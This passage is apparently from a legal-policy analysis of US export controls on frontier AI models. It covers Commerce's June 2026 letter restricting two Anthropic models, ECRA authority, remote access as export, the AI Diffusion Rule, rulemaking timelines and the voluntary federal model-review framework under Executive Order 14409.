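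Subsection (b) requires the Commerce Secretary to control "technology identified pursuant to subsection (a)", either by publishing regulations or through interim controls, "such as by informing a person that a license is required for export". So Congress expressly approved letters, but on the natural reading only for technology that the agencies have already identified. The word "interim" fits this reading because Commerce can send letters as soon as the agencies identify a technology and write the detailed regulation later.

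Lawyers read the section in much the same way when it was new. Akin Gump's *The Export Control Reform Act and Possible New Controls* told companies that the law effectively required an interagency process to identify technologies and add controls on them, and advised those working on artificial intelligence to start preparing comments. The four House members who wrote to Lutnick on 18 June asked whether the department had completed this process before it treated the two models as an emerging technology, and if not, what allowed it to skip the process. (The letter from the Office of Rep. Liccardo cites paragraph (b)(2)(B), but the requirement for comments is in (a)(2)(C).)

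The government might argue that the identification had already happened. In 2018 Commerce invited comments on a list of broad fields that included artificial intelligence. But Akin Gump's *Commerce Gives Industry 30 Days to Provide Comments Regarding Possible Export Controls* explained at the time that the department proposed no controls in that notice and was asking for help in creating criteria. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 is a better candidate, since it controlled the weights of certain models and BIS took comments on it, but relying on it would have been awkward for an administration that had refused to enforce it. Agencies may also have identified the technology in a classified process. The statute lets them use classified information but still requires a comment period.

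Section 4817 also contains a limit that helps Anthropic. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act protects trade in "informational materials," such as books and films, from certain presidential controls, and section 4817(b)(4) applies the same exception to any control that Commerce makes under subsection (b). Harvard Law Review describes the exception as a limit that the EAR lack, which may be right for export controls in general but not for those made under subsection (b). By citing section 4817, Lutnick made it easier to argue that the exception covers a language model or its answers. Whether it does is a new question, which an Anthropic customer has raised in its lawsuit.

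The government's best reply is that it does not need section 4817. Another part of ECRA, section 4813(a)(15), gives Commerce a general power to inform people individually that they need a licence, without first identifying an emerging technology. The House members asked whether the department was also relying on this power. If section 744.22(b) is based on it, the June letter could be valid even if relying on section 4817 was a mistake.

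Mayer Brown mentions a more conventional option, the 0Y521 holding category, which covers items that BIS wants to control before it has settled their permanent place on the control list. BIS could have published an entry there describing the technical features that worried it. Other developers would then have known whether their own models were close to being covered.

### Whether using a model remotely is an export

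Both grounds depend on Anthropic exporting something when a foreigner uses its models. The export could be sending a model abroad or "releasing" it to a foreign person inside the United States, which is called a deemed export. Under the regulations, a release happens when inspecting an item reveals technology or source code, or when people exchange either one in speech or writing.

The letter's legal case is strongest for Anthropic's own foreign staff. Some employees work directly with the weights, and Harvard Law Review accepts that giving a person access to weights is probably a release of technology. Rozenshtein also considers the weights the clearest fit for export controls. If a cloud company hosted a copy of the weights in a data centre abroad, the model itself would cross the border, and Commerce would have an equally simple case.

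An ordinary user never receives the model's weights, source code or design. Three BIS advisory opinions on cloud services cover this situation, and none supports Lutnick's position. BIS (2009) concluded that renting out computing capacity over the internet is not subject to the EAR, because the provider does not send the customer any commodity, software or technology. In January 2011 BIS applied the same reasoning to deemed exports. Because the provider is not the exporter of its customers' data, it makes no deemed export when its foreign network administrators monitor that data.

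The November 2014 opinion deals with the service most like a chatbot. BIS (2014) considered software that customers use in the cloud, with all its features, without downloading it. DeButts (2014) wrote that the opinion completed the explanation of how providers could serve foreign customers without export authorisation. A company that let foreigners use Claude over the internet could reasonably have thought that it didn't need authorisation either.

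But Nixon Peabody's *The Export Control Implications of Cloud Computing* (2011) noted that the first two opinions covered only a limited range of scenarios and left the burden of compliance on the user. The 2009 reasoning was that only the customer, who decides what to store and run, can be the exporter. Export Law Blog's *Once More Unto the Breach* (2011) found this a little strange. It is stranger for a language model, because the provider's system writes the answer, which may contain knowledge the customer did not have. Commerce can fairly argue that nobody at BIS was thinking at the time about a service that writes exploit code on request.

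The argument from outputs avoids the difficulty about weights. Rozenshtein observes that "technology" in export law includes information necessary to develop or use a controlled item. Some of Fable 5's answers might meet that definition, for example if they showed a user how to build a controlled hacking tool, and Anthropic plainly transfers its answers to users. The argument has some support in existing regulations, which control certain technology for developing "intrusion software" but exempt exchanges made to disclose vulnerabilities.

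Almost all of a model's answers have nothing to do with hacking, so Commerce would have to show that Anthropic's safeguards were too weak to block the few that do, leaving a ban on all foreign access as the only safe option. Rozenshtein calls this a justification on "prophylactic grounds" and notes that it depends on the disputed facts about the jailbreak. Mayer Brown adds that Lutnick never named the controlled items that the models' information was supposed to help develop. Harvard Law Review objects that he restricted the models themselves, and that answers nobody has yet requested are at most potential access to technology. BIS said in a 2016 rule that potential access is not a release.

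Commerce could instead base its argument on distillation, in which someone sends a model a huge number of questions and trains another model on the replies. Done well, this gives the second model some of the first model's ability without anyone stealing the weights. Anthropic has accused Chinese laboratories, including DeepSeek, of extracting capabilities this way, so it can't easily dismiss the danger.

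Harvard Law Review responds by comparing models to ordinary software. Programmers write source code, which people can read, and convert it into object code, which computers run. A skilled engineer can sometimes work backwards from object code to source code, but the regulations still exclude object code from deemed exports. If the possibility of slow, difficult extraction doesn't make sharing object code a release, it is hard to see why distillation should make every conversation with a model a release. The comparison is limited because the exclusion applies to foreigners inside the United States, and sending object code abroad is still an export. Even so, distillation seems a better reason to restrict customers who send suspicious numbers of requests than to cut off a single user asking for help with a spreadsheet.

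### The Remote Access Security Act

Five months before the June letter, the House of Representatives voted to give Commerce the power that Lutnick later assumed it had. The bill passed by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026 and went to the Senate Banking Committee, according to The Lobby News' *Remote Access Security Act*. It would add "remote access" to ECRA alongside exports. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Remote Access Security Act* defines this as a foreign person's use of a controlled item over a network from a different location, if the Secretary finds that the use could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy.

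The bill's supporters believed that existing law left a gap. In the debate, reproduced in the Congressional Record's *Remote Access Security Act* (2026), its sponsor, Mike Lawler, said that physical export controls "do not apply to remote access of items". Most speakers were thinking of Chinese companies renting advanced chips, but one also mentioned access to tools for offensive cyber operations. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that BIS itself had advocated for the bill, apparently because it thought it needed a change in the law.

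This is awkward for the government but does not settle the matter. One chamber's opinion in 2026 is weak evidence of what Congress meant in 2018, and legislators sometimes pass a bill to remove doubt about a power an agency may already have. Gabe Amo, who led for the Democrats in the debate, said only that the law does not "explicitly" cover remote access. BIS has since asserted authority over remote access to chips without waiting for Congress, in its interim final rule of November 2026.

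The Remote Access Security Act had still not become law when WilmerHale wrote on 18 November. In early December congressional leaders agreed to attach three other export-control bills to the annual defence legislation, and Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* does not list the Act among them. If the Senate does not pass it before this Congress ends in January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it in the next Congress.

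The bill would still allow private letters. It would amend section 4813(a)(15) so that Commerce could inform a single company that it needs a licence to provide remote access. Commerce would have to keep two congressional committees informed about any regulations it was planning, in a classified setting if necessary, but the bill does not require this for letters. A future Secretary could send another developer a letter much like the one Anthropic received, with a far stronger claim that the law covers remote use.

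## How general rules are made and how long they take

Commerce would have needed a general rule to restrict every model as capable as Fable 5. Many federal rules take years, which is the usual argument for acting by letter, but Congress exempted export controls from most of the rulemaking procedure that other agencies have to follow.

### The ordinary procedure

An agency starts by working out what it wants to require and why. Its staff gather evidence, estimate costs and draft a text, and other departments may ask for changes. The public sees almost none of this, and there is usually no deadline.

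If the draft is significant, it goes to the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), the White House office that checks rules against the president's priorities and circulates them to other departments. Executive Order 12866, which has governed this review since 1993, normally gives OIRA up to 90 days, which can be extended. Some rules are never published. BIS sent OIRA a final rule called "AI Action Plan Implementation" on 26 February 2026, and OIRA announced on 13 March that BIS had withdrawn it, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). The blogger did not know why.

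A proposal that survives appears in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal, along with the legal authority for it. Anyone can then comment. The APA sets no minimum comment period, but agencies commonly allow 30 to 60 days. The agency has to consider the comments and answer the significant points, meaning those that would justify changing the rule if they were right. If it changes the rule so much that the public could not have foreseen the new version, it may have to ask for comments again.

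If the rule is significant, its final text goes back to OIRA. The agency then publishes the text with an explanation. The usual 30-day wait before a rule takes effect becomes 60 days for most "major" rules, such as those with an annual economic effect of $100 million or more.

An election can undo all of this work. BIS had not finalized its 2024 proposal on safety test results when President Trump took office in January 2025 and revoked the Biden order that the proposal was based on.

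### How agencies skip the procedure

Emergencies are the standard case for the "good cause" exception, since advance notice of a rule may itself cause harm. The agency must state its reasons in the rule, and a company can ask a court to reject them. Agencies often use the exception. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, found in 2012 that agencies had issued about 35% of major rules between 2003 and 2010 without a proposal. Good cause was a common reason.

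The exception for military and foreign affairs functions removes both the comment period and the 30-day wait, while an agency relying on good cause has to justify skipping the wait separately. To use it, an agency must show that its rule really involves such a function, and some courts have wanted evidence that public debate would damage relations with other countries.

BIS needs neither exception, because section 4821 of title 50 of the U.S. Code, which is part of ECRA, exempts functions under that statute from the APA's sections on rulemaking and judicial review. BIS can therefore publish a rule without first proposing it and make it binding the same day, without finding an emergency. It did so on 15 January 2026 with *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which changed how officials consider applications to export certain semiconductors. But when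 BIS uses ECRA's process for identifying emerging technologies, it must hold the comment period that process requires.

BIS can also halt a published rule quickly. On 30 September 2025 it issued an interim final rule that extended its controls to affiliates of certain companies on its lists. About six weeks later, it suspended the rule until 9 November 2026 (BIS, 2025).

A general export rule must go to Congress. Under the Congressional Review Act of 1996, an agency must send each new rule to both houses and to GAO before it can take effect, and Congress then has 60 days to use special procedures to reject it. The act exempts rules of "particular applicability". GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) explains that these are rules addressed to an identified entity about what it may or may not do. The June letter fits that description well, so by writing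 to one company, Commerce probably also avoided having to report the restriction to Congress.

### How much time a letter saves

The exemption in section 4821 makes the June letter look less necessary. Lutnick's requirement reached Anthropic on a Friday evening. The Federal Register does not come out on weekends, but BIS could probably have published a rule early the following week. The government can also hold a company to an unpublished requirement if the company has actual notice of its terms, so officials could perhaps have given Anthropic the text on Friday and published it on Monday. By this estimate, skipping publication saved a few days at most.

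It saved much more time on drafting. Lutnick only had to name two products, whereas a general rule has to describe a class of models. Officials would have had to decide which cyber abilities made a model too dangerous and how to measure them, then find out which other companies' models met the description. If GPT-5.5 could do the tasks in Amazon's report, as Anthropic says, a rule based on those tasks would also have covered OpenAI and perhaps several other developers. More officials would have objected, and the White House would have had to think harder about the cost.

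Some of that delay is useful, because an agency that has to write a general definition finds out whether the danger is limited to one product. If officials had asked that question on 12 June, they might have learned about the other models before shutting down Fable 5 rather than after.

Comments that arrive after a rule is in force are a weaker check than comments on a proposal. In its 2012 study, GAO sampled 123 major rules that agencies had issued without a proposal. Agencies asked for comments on 77 of them, but for 26 of those 77 they never responded to the comments or issued a follow-up rule. When agencies did respond, they often improved the rule. An interim final rule can therefore be fast and still open to correction, but only if the agency revisits it.

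### What studies of rulemaking have measured

In a 2009 report, GAO examined 16 rules from several agencies and found that they took about four years on average, ranging from about one year to nearly 14. These figures suggest that ambitious rules can take many years, but 16 selected cases are not enough to establish how long a typical rule takes. GAO also found that agencies kept little data on how long their rules took. Only the Department of Transportation could show that it routinely tracked its own milestones.

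The average does not show how much of the time was due to procedure. Many scholars of administrative law believe that requirements added since the 1970s have "ossified" rulemaking, making it so laborious that agencies give up or turn to informal methods. In 2010, Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee tested this on a large set of federal rules from 1983 to 2006, checking whether rules subject to more procedural requirements, such as White House review, took longer to finish. They found that procedure generally did not stop agencies from issuing rules in a reasonable time. Some requirements were associated with faster completion, though the effect could reverse the longer a rule took.

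This is good evidence against the claim that comments and reviews always halt rulemaking, but it does not show that procedure causes no delay. Important rules attract more procedure but also more staff and political attention, which may hide some of the delay. The Yackees also started counting at the published proposal. An agency might spend three years preparing a proposal that could survive a lawsuit, or drop the idea before proposing it, and their measure would miss both. GAO's case studies included the work before the proposal, which may partly explain why its times are so much longer.

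BIS can skip notice and comment, but its rules still often take years. Its November 2018 request for comments on emerging technologies listed 14 fields, including artificial intelligence, quantum technology and additive manufacturing (industrial 3D printing). BIS controlled one narrow kind of AI software in January 2020, about 14 months later. It added worldwide controls on quantum computers and some additive-manufacturing equipment only in September 2024, in an interim final rule that Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *New Export Controls on Advanced Technologies* summarises. It first controlled the weights of general-purpose AI models in January 2025, more than six years after the request.

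Not all six years should count as delay. In 2018 nobody had trained a model nearly as capable as those the 2025 rule covered, so there was little for BIS to control. BIS also tries to persuade allies to adopt the same controls, since foreign competitors can otherwise sell what American companies may not. No law made BIS go through a long comment process before publishing any of these controls, so most of the time must have gone on deciding what to control and getting other departments to agree. A faster legal procedure would do little to shorten either step.

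### The AI Diffusion Rule

The January 2025 control was part of the AI Diffusion Rule, the only general US rule that has required licences for AI model weights. BIS put the rule into effect on 13 January, a week before the Biden administration ended, and the Federal Register published it two days later. The public had until 15 May to comment, according to Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence “Diffusion” Rulemaking* (2025). Most compliance duties began that day.

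Most of the rule was about advanced AI chips. It required a licence to export them to any country, then relaxed that requirement depending on the destination. Eighteen close partners formed the top tier, and most other countries faced limits on how much computing power they could import. BIS hoped these controls would influence where companies built the data centres that train frontier models.

BIS labelled the provision on weights 4E091 on its control list and set the threshold at 10^26 (a hundred trillion trillion) training operations. An Nvidia H100, a chip that many developers used at the time, can do roughly 10^15 operations a second in theory and perhaps 40% of that in a real training run. At that rate, 100,000 H100s would take about a month to reach the threshold. Only a few companies could afford such a run in January 2025.

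A count of training operations is practical as a legal test in two ways. The developer knows the number before training starts, so it can plan for a licence, and officials can check the number against records of chips and electricity. Officials can't apply a test based on dangerous capabilities until somebody has built the model and tried to make it do something harmful.

The licence requirement had exceptions for some trusted recipients. It could also apply to models trained abroad, because BIS claimed jurisdiction over weights above the threshold if a company had produced them with controlled American chips. GAO notes that BIS told exporters to treat certain training of controlled models as a warning sign and to check whether they could lawfully send the resulting weights to their destination.

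BIS did not control published weights. It also left out private models that were less powerful than the best published one, since a licence for those would protect very little. The reasoning makes sense for weights that are already public. For new models, it oddly meant that a developer needed a licence to send private weights to one foreign customer but not to publish the same weights worldwide. A government worried mainly about misuse would normally want the opposite, since nobody can recall published weights.

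The rule also controlled weights but did not restrict ordinary remote use. If it had been fully enforced, a company like Anthropic would have needed a licence to put a covered model's weights on a server in many other countries, but someone in Canada could still have used the same model running in Virginia. Lutnick's letter went well beyond this rule, the only general one BIS had written about AI models.

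### How the rule ended

Chipmakers and countries outside the top tier opposed the rule. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told a Senate hearing that it had signalled to 120 nations that they could not count on the United States for AI, according to ABC News' *Trump administration rescinds curbs on AI chip exports to foreign markets*.

On 13 May 2025, two days before the compliance date, Commerce announced that it would not enforce the rule. By then BIS had decided to abandon it, though the comment period was still open. BIS (2025) lists 67 comments.

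Many people mistakenly concluded that the rule was gone. ABC News reported that Commerce "has rescinded" it. The headline of Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* has the same error, although the article correctly describes a plan to rescind. Commerce's own wording added to the confusion. According to GAO, the department posted two versions of its press release, one saying that it had "initiated" the rescission and the other that it had "announced" it. In January 2026 Commerce told GAO that the rule was still in the Code of Federal Regulations and that the department had not yet taken the steps needed to remove it.

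The AI Diffusion Rule had moved an older licence requirement, for chips going to companies headquartered in China, to a different section of the regulations. Because BIS was ignoring the rule, exporters asked whether it still enforced the older requirement. BIS had to issue guidance saying that it did, according to Holland & Knight (2026).

Senator Elizabeth Warren asked GAO whether the announcement was a rule. Commerce argued that it was only telling the public how it planned to use its enforcement discretion. GAO disagreed on 12 May 2026, because the announcement applied to everyone the AI Diffusion Rule covered and Commerce was behaving as if that rule no longer existed. GAO concluded that Commerce should have submitted the announcement to Congress before it took effect. The planned rescission did not yet need to go to Congress, because Commerce had not carried it out.

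The formal rescission came on 19 November 2026, more than 18 months after the announcement. Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026) says it largely formalised the existing position. That is true of what companies had to do in practice, but when Lutnick wrote to Anthropic in June, the regulations still contained a published control on the weights of frontier models. His department was ignoring that control while threatening penalties under a private letter.

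### The remote-access rule of November 2026

BIS rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule in the same interim final rule that restricted remote access to advanced chips. Companies headquartered in China could not lawfully buy the best American chips, but many had been renting time on them in data centres outside China, especially in Southeast Asia.

Under the new section 744.24, a supplier needs a licence if it knows that its chips are going to a foreign data centre that gives such companies access to more than a set amount of computing power. The rule also covers access by companies based in other countries under a US arms embargo, and by subsidiaries of any of these companies. The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", BIS's measure of a chip's speed, added up across linked data centres. National Law Review (2026) estimates that 758 of Nvidia's H100 chips would exceed it.

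The supplier must find out who the data centre's customers are and who owns them. If the data centre can't or won't say, BIS presumes that the supplier knows of a violation unless the supplier resolves the doubt first. BIS also added a licence requirement for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it sees a high risk that buyers will pass them on.

The rule applied to new transactions from the day it was published but gave existing business time to adjust. Data centres that already provided large amounts of computing power to the restricted companies got 90 days to obtain a licence. WilmerHale notes that chips in transit could still arrive under the old rules within 30 days. Anthropic's customers got no such period in June, though Commerce could have included one in a letter too.

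An October 2023 rule restricted chips sent to other countries "for an entity" based in China. BIS now says this rule already required a licence if the Chinese company was the exclusive or primary remote user of a data centre, meaning it used more than half of the computing power. BIS tells companies that broke this requirement to report themselves.

National Law Review mocks the idea that a ban had existed for three years without anyone noticing. The 2023 text did not expressly mention renting computing power, and BIS's older advisory opinions on cloud services suggested that renting it was allowed. A BIS policy statement from May 2025 also casts doubt on the claim. It warned that supplying chips to a data centre that would train AI models for Chinese companies was a red flag for possible weapons or military-intelligence uses, Mondaq reports. If the 2023 rule had already banned the largest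 of these arrangements, BIS would probably have said so then.

BIS's reading has some merit. If a data centre in Malaysia buys chips to serve a single Chinese tenant, it is natural to say that it bought them "for" that tenant. The older opinions dealt with providing computing power as a service, whereas the 2023 rule restricts the shipment of chips. BIS presents the new rule as a logical extension of its existing controls, according to Greenberg Traurig's *BIS Interim Final Rule Targets Remote Access To Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). But the 50% test was not in the regulations in 2024. General rules are supposed to tell companies in advance what they must do, and they lose much of that advantage when an agency announces a new reading and applies it to past conduct.

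This rule also took a long time. Commerce promised it in May 2025 as a replacement for the AI Diffusion Rule and took 18 months to issue it, even though it had no legal duty to publish a proposal first. WilmerHale sees signs of a split between agencies over whether to issue the rule at all. Legal 500 points out that BIS still does not explain what it will consider when it reviews licences for data centres, or what happens if an applicant gets no answer within the 90 days. Companies can raise these problems in their comments, but the rule already binds them.

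### Why thresholds age

General rules need a test that everyone can apply, but when technology changes quickly, a fixed number soon stops measuring what officials cared about. BIS introduced broad controls on advanced chips in October 2022 and had to revise them a year later to close loopholes. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* (2023) cites press reports that further updates would follow at least annually. Such rules need updating partly because companies can design products to stay below a published limit, as Nvidia did with its H20 chip for China.

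For AI models, a limit on training operations can become too loose because developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computation. Epoch AI, a research institute, estimated in 2024 that the amount needed for a given level of performance in language models had halved about every eight months. If that trend continued, a developer in November 2026, when BIS rescinded the rule, could have matched a January 2025 model trained with 10^26 operations by using only about 1.5 × 10^25, far below the threshold. Developers can also improve a model by using more computation when it answers, or by training it on the outputs of a larger one. The threshold doesn't count that extra computation, or most of the computation that went into the larger model.

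The same limit can also become too strict. As chips get cheaper and faster, more companies can afford 10^26 operations, and a rule meant for a handful of frontier developers starts to cover ordinary products. Faster chips also make the limit for data centres easier to exceed. National Law Review estimates that it takes 758 H100s to exceed it but only 223 of Nvidia's newer B300s, so in a few years a fairly small data centre might qualify.

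In 2025, BIS exempted private models weaker than the best published one, so that its control would narrow as open models improved. This addressed the problem of a threshold becoming needlessly strict, but not that of small models becoming dangerous. Officials could instead test capabilities directly, as Executive Order 14409 does with its classified cyber threshold. Such a test tracks the danger more closely, but a developer may not know whether its model is covered until after it has paid for the training.

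### What a holding category offers

BIS created the 0Y521 holding category in 2012 for items that fit nowhere else on the control list. If the Defense and State departments agree, BIS can add an item that gives the United States a significant military or intelligence advantage, or one that BIS wants to control for foreign policy reasons. The entry is public and applies to every company whose product fits the description. Exporters then need a licence to export the item anywhere except Canada.

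BIS used this category in January 2020 to control a type of AI software. The entry defined the software by what it did, without naming a company or setting a limit on computing power. The software let a user mark objects such as vehicles or houses in satellite images, adjusted the examples for differences in scale, colour and rotation, trained a neural network on them, and used the network to find similar objects in other images. The control took effect on the day BIS published it, and the public had 60 days to comment.

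A 0Y521 entry lasts one year unless BIS extends it or moves the item to a permanent place on the list. BIS can extend the entry twice, for a year each time, if the government has proposed the control to the relevant group of allied countries. After that, BIS can extend it only if the head of BIS finds that doing so serves national security or foreign policy. An outdated threshold therefore lapses unless officials act to keep it. The AI Diffusion Rule, by contrast, stayed in the regulations for a year and a half after officials had abandoned it.

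If Commerce had used this category in June, as Mayer Brown suggested, Anthropic could have argued publicly about whether the description fitted Fable 5. But BIS would still have had to show that remote use counts as an export, since a 0Y521 entry controls the same kinds of item as the rest of the list. Officials would also have needed a description precise enough for companies to apply but vague enough that attackers couldn't learn from it how the jailbreak worked. That might have taken days or weeks, even with no comment period beforehand.

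## Voluntary review and informal guidance that binds in practice

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, ten days before Lutnick wrote to Anthropic. The order takes a milder approach to dangerous models than Lutnick's letter did. A developer can let the government examine a powerful model before other outsiders get it, or decline. By the end of the summer, critics on the left and the right were calling the arrangement a licensing system, because every developer had seen what happened to Anthropic.

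### What the executive order says

The White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) gave three departments 60 days to create a classified process for benchmarking models' cyber capabilities and to design a voluntary framework with AI developers. The departments are the Treasury, the Pentagon (acting through the National Security Agency, or NSA) and Homeland Security (acting through its cybersecurity agency, CISA). The benchmarking process must include a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model".

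The NSA director decides which models the order covers, after consulting the national cyber director, the president's science adviser and the head of CISA. Only cyber abilities count, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking would not be covered. The agencies share their assessments with developers "as appropriate", so they can tell a company its result without telling it the threshold. The order doesn't say whether the director may designate a model whose developer never asked for a review.

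Under the framework, a developer can ask the government whether a model it is still building will be covered. If so, the developer can give the government access to the model for up to 30 days, under terms that protect the developer's secrets. The developer can also work with officials to choose the "trusted partners" that will use the model early.

The order counts the 30 days back from the day the developer plans to release the model to "other trusted partners", which comes before public release. It sets no limit on how long those partners may have the model to themselves, so a company that followed every step could wait well over 30 days before selling to everyone. Many reporters, including Forlini (2026) in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, instead describe the 30 days as a period before public release.

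Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* notes that earlier drafts of the order reportedly gave the government 90 days, and that the order has no criteria for choosing partners. Anthropic had already quarrelled with officials over who could use its first Mythos model. Choosing partners jointly might have prevented that quarrel, or at least caused it to happen before anyone had access.

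The order does not specify what happens after a review. It sets no standard that a model must meet and gives the reviewers no power to demand changes or a delay. Section 3(c) states that nothing in the section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Just Security argues that Trump could not lawfully have created such a requirement anyway, because the order cites no statute that would support it, and that the courts would quickly have blocked it.

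That clause protects developers less than it seems to. It limits what section 3 authorises but not the powers officials have from other sources, and section 5(a) expressly preserves the authority Congress has given to any department. Commerce could therefore use the export-control statute ten days later without contradicting the order's wording, though the letter is hard to reconcile with the order's promise of collaboration. Section 5(c) adds that the order creates no right enforceable in court, so a developer that shares its model can't use the order to sue if the review runs to 40 days, or if another department restricts the model after the NSA has raised no objection.

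### A framework that only some companies have read

An official told Axios that the administration had finished the framework by the 1 August deadline (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026). Axios reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had commented on a draft. Semafor's sources said that those companies and Meta had not yet seen details ahead of a White House briefing on 4 August. Both reports could be true if the companies commented on an early draft and then heard nothing, but neither outlet offers that explanation.

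Accounts of the briefing also differ. Forlini lists Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and "a variety of smaller companies". In *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, Nolan (2026) cites a source who said that only a handful of companies were in the room when officials discussed the framework. Nolan writes that the attendees agreed to the arrangement, but Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that the White House announced no agreements. People outside the process therefore cannot tell which developers have signed up, or whether a document to sign existed.

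The White House decided to show the framework's details only to participating companies, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). The order classifies the benchmark but not the framework. An official accepted that distinction but told Axios that the government did not have to broadcast everything unclassified. In September a coalition of left-wing and right-wing groups asked for the framework to be published, as Stan (2026) reports in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, and several senators wrote to the administration with questions. The framework was still secret on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, and on 13 October, when Conner (2026) published *The Many Open Questions* in Lawfare. No outlet appears to have reported its publication since.

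Outsiders know of the framework's contents only through unnamed people who attended the briefings. They told Axios, for *Scoop* (2026), published on 4 August, that a covered model must be closed-source, have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks, but that the framework doesn't clearly define the last two criteria. This is vaguer than the order, which makes coverage depend on a measured threshold. Possibly the classified threshold determines which models are covered, and officials gave the companies only a summary.

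The same sources said that reviewers would keep a submitted model in a high-security environment with detailed access logs, and that employees' access would be limited. Nolan takes this to include the developer's own staff. If she is right, a company that takes part might have to go up to a month without its best model, which it would otherwise use to write code and do research. Officials encouraged companies to submit models that were nearly ready to launch, which makes the test results more relevant but leaves less time to fix any problems the testers find.

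The framework excludes open models, whose weights anyone can download. It reportedly states that nothing in it restricts such models once developers have released them. The government would therefore review closed models before release, even though they can still be switched off afterwards, but not open ones, which nobody can recall. BIS had made a similar choice in the AI Diffusion Rule. One defence of the exclusion is that a voluntary American review would not reach Chinese developers, who publish some of the strongest open models, and would only slow their American competitors. Nolan found open-model developers divided. Some expected the exclusion to help companies trying to catch up, while others feared that customers would prefer closed models that seemed to have government approval.

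### How the government staged the release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI went through a version of this process before the framework existed. On 24 June its chief executive, Sam Altman, discussed GPT-5.6 with Lutnick, who wanted to be sure that all relevant parts of the government had tested and approved the model. A source told Axios that officials stepped in because the model had "Mythos-like" capability (*Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release*, 2026). On 26 June OpenAI launched the model in a limited preview.

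About 20 partners took part, and The Next Web's *OpenAI wins US clearance for a broad GPT-5.6 rollout* describes them as a government-managed access list. Fortune (2026) reports a milder description from OpenAI, in which the company shared customers' names and the government gave feedback. The two accounts may differ little in practice, since the government had approved all the customers who got access first. OpenAI linked the phased launch to Executive Order 14409 and said it was acting at the government's request because the framework wasn't ready.

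Staff at Commerce's Center for AI Standards and Innovation then ran further tests, and OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer their questions. The administration cleared a wide release on 8 July, according to an Axios *Scoop* (2026). OpenAI launched the next day, 13 days after the preview. This delay was mild compared with the 18 days that Anthropic's models were unavailable or restricted, and OpenAI's customers lost nothing they already had.

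Altman had told the public it was "bad news" that the launch would be limited. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* treats the episode as proof that the process is voluntary in name only, and the controls on Anthropic as an implicit threat to every later model. The centre is a progressive advocacy group and plainly hostile to Trump, though it accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate. Adam Thierer of the free-market R Street Institute told Nolan that the administration was building a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime".

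They may be right about the effect, but the timing allows another explanation. Axios' source said OpenAI had been working with officials on the release since before Anthropic withdrew its models. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported in May that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI had signed agreements to let the government test their models. Developers were therefore cooperating before anyone threatened them. OpenAI's arrangement in late June seems new because it gave officials a say over its customers and launch date as well as a chance to test.

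Evidence from later releases is thinner. Forlini reports that Google said on 21 July it had given the government access to its 3.5 Flash Cyber model before launch. There is no sign that officials delayed the model or chose its users. No developer is known to have refused a review under the framework, so the consequences of refusing are unknown. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, has remarked that companies now know which tools his agency has. He may have meant this as a statement of fact, but a company considering a refusal would probably take it as a warning.

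### The White House accord

On 29 September Trump and the heads of six companies signed another voluntary document, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes a single page that commits the companies to monitor their models during training and use, have an internal team check those controls, and hire outside auditors. A committee of independent board members reviews the audits. The accord gives officials no role in approving a launch. It has no formal enforcement mechanism, and Trump called it "morally binding", according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026).

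Channel NewsAsia's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the signatories met administration officials on 3 December and accepted some deadlines. They are to have an internal team and an external auditor by 31 December, and minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027. These promises are public, so outsiders can at least notice if a company misses a deadline.

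### When guidance counts as a rule

Agencies have long published advice that companies follow even though they do not have to. The Administrative Procedure Act distinguishes such advice from legislative rules, which an agency makes under a power that Congress gave it and which bind the public as a statute does. An interpretive rule states what the agency thinks an existing law means. A general statement of policy describes how the agency plans to use its discretion, for instance which violations it will pursue first. Legislative rules normally need notice and comment, but these two kinds of documents do not because in theory they change nobody's duties.

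An agency can therefore be tempted to call a document guidance and then treat it as law. In *Pacific Gas & Electric v. Federal Power Commission* (1974), the federal appeals court in Washington, DC, which hears many cases against agencies, said that when an agency applies a policy statement to someone, it must defend the result as if it had never issued the statement.

The same court developed a practical test in *Appalachian Power v. EPA* (2000). The Environmental Protection Agency had issued guidance on how often factories and power plants must monitor their emissions. State officials wrote the permits, but the EPA could object to them, and in the guidance it told states to demand more monitoring than some existing standards required. In the last paragraph, the EPA described the document as guidance that created no rights. Despite this disclaimer, the judges asked whether the agency treated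 the document as controlling, based enforcement on it, or led companies and states to believe that it would reject permits that did not comply. If so, the document was binding "for all practical purposes". The court set the guidance aside because the EPA had skipped notice and comment.

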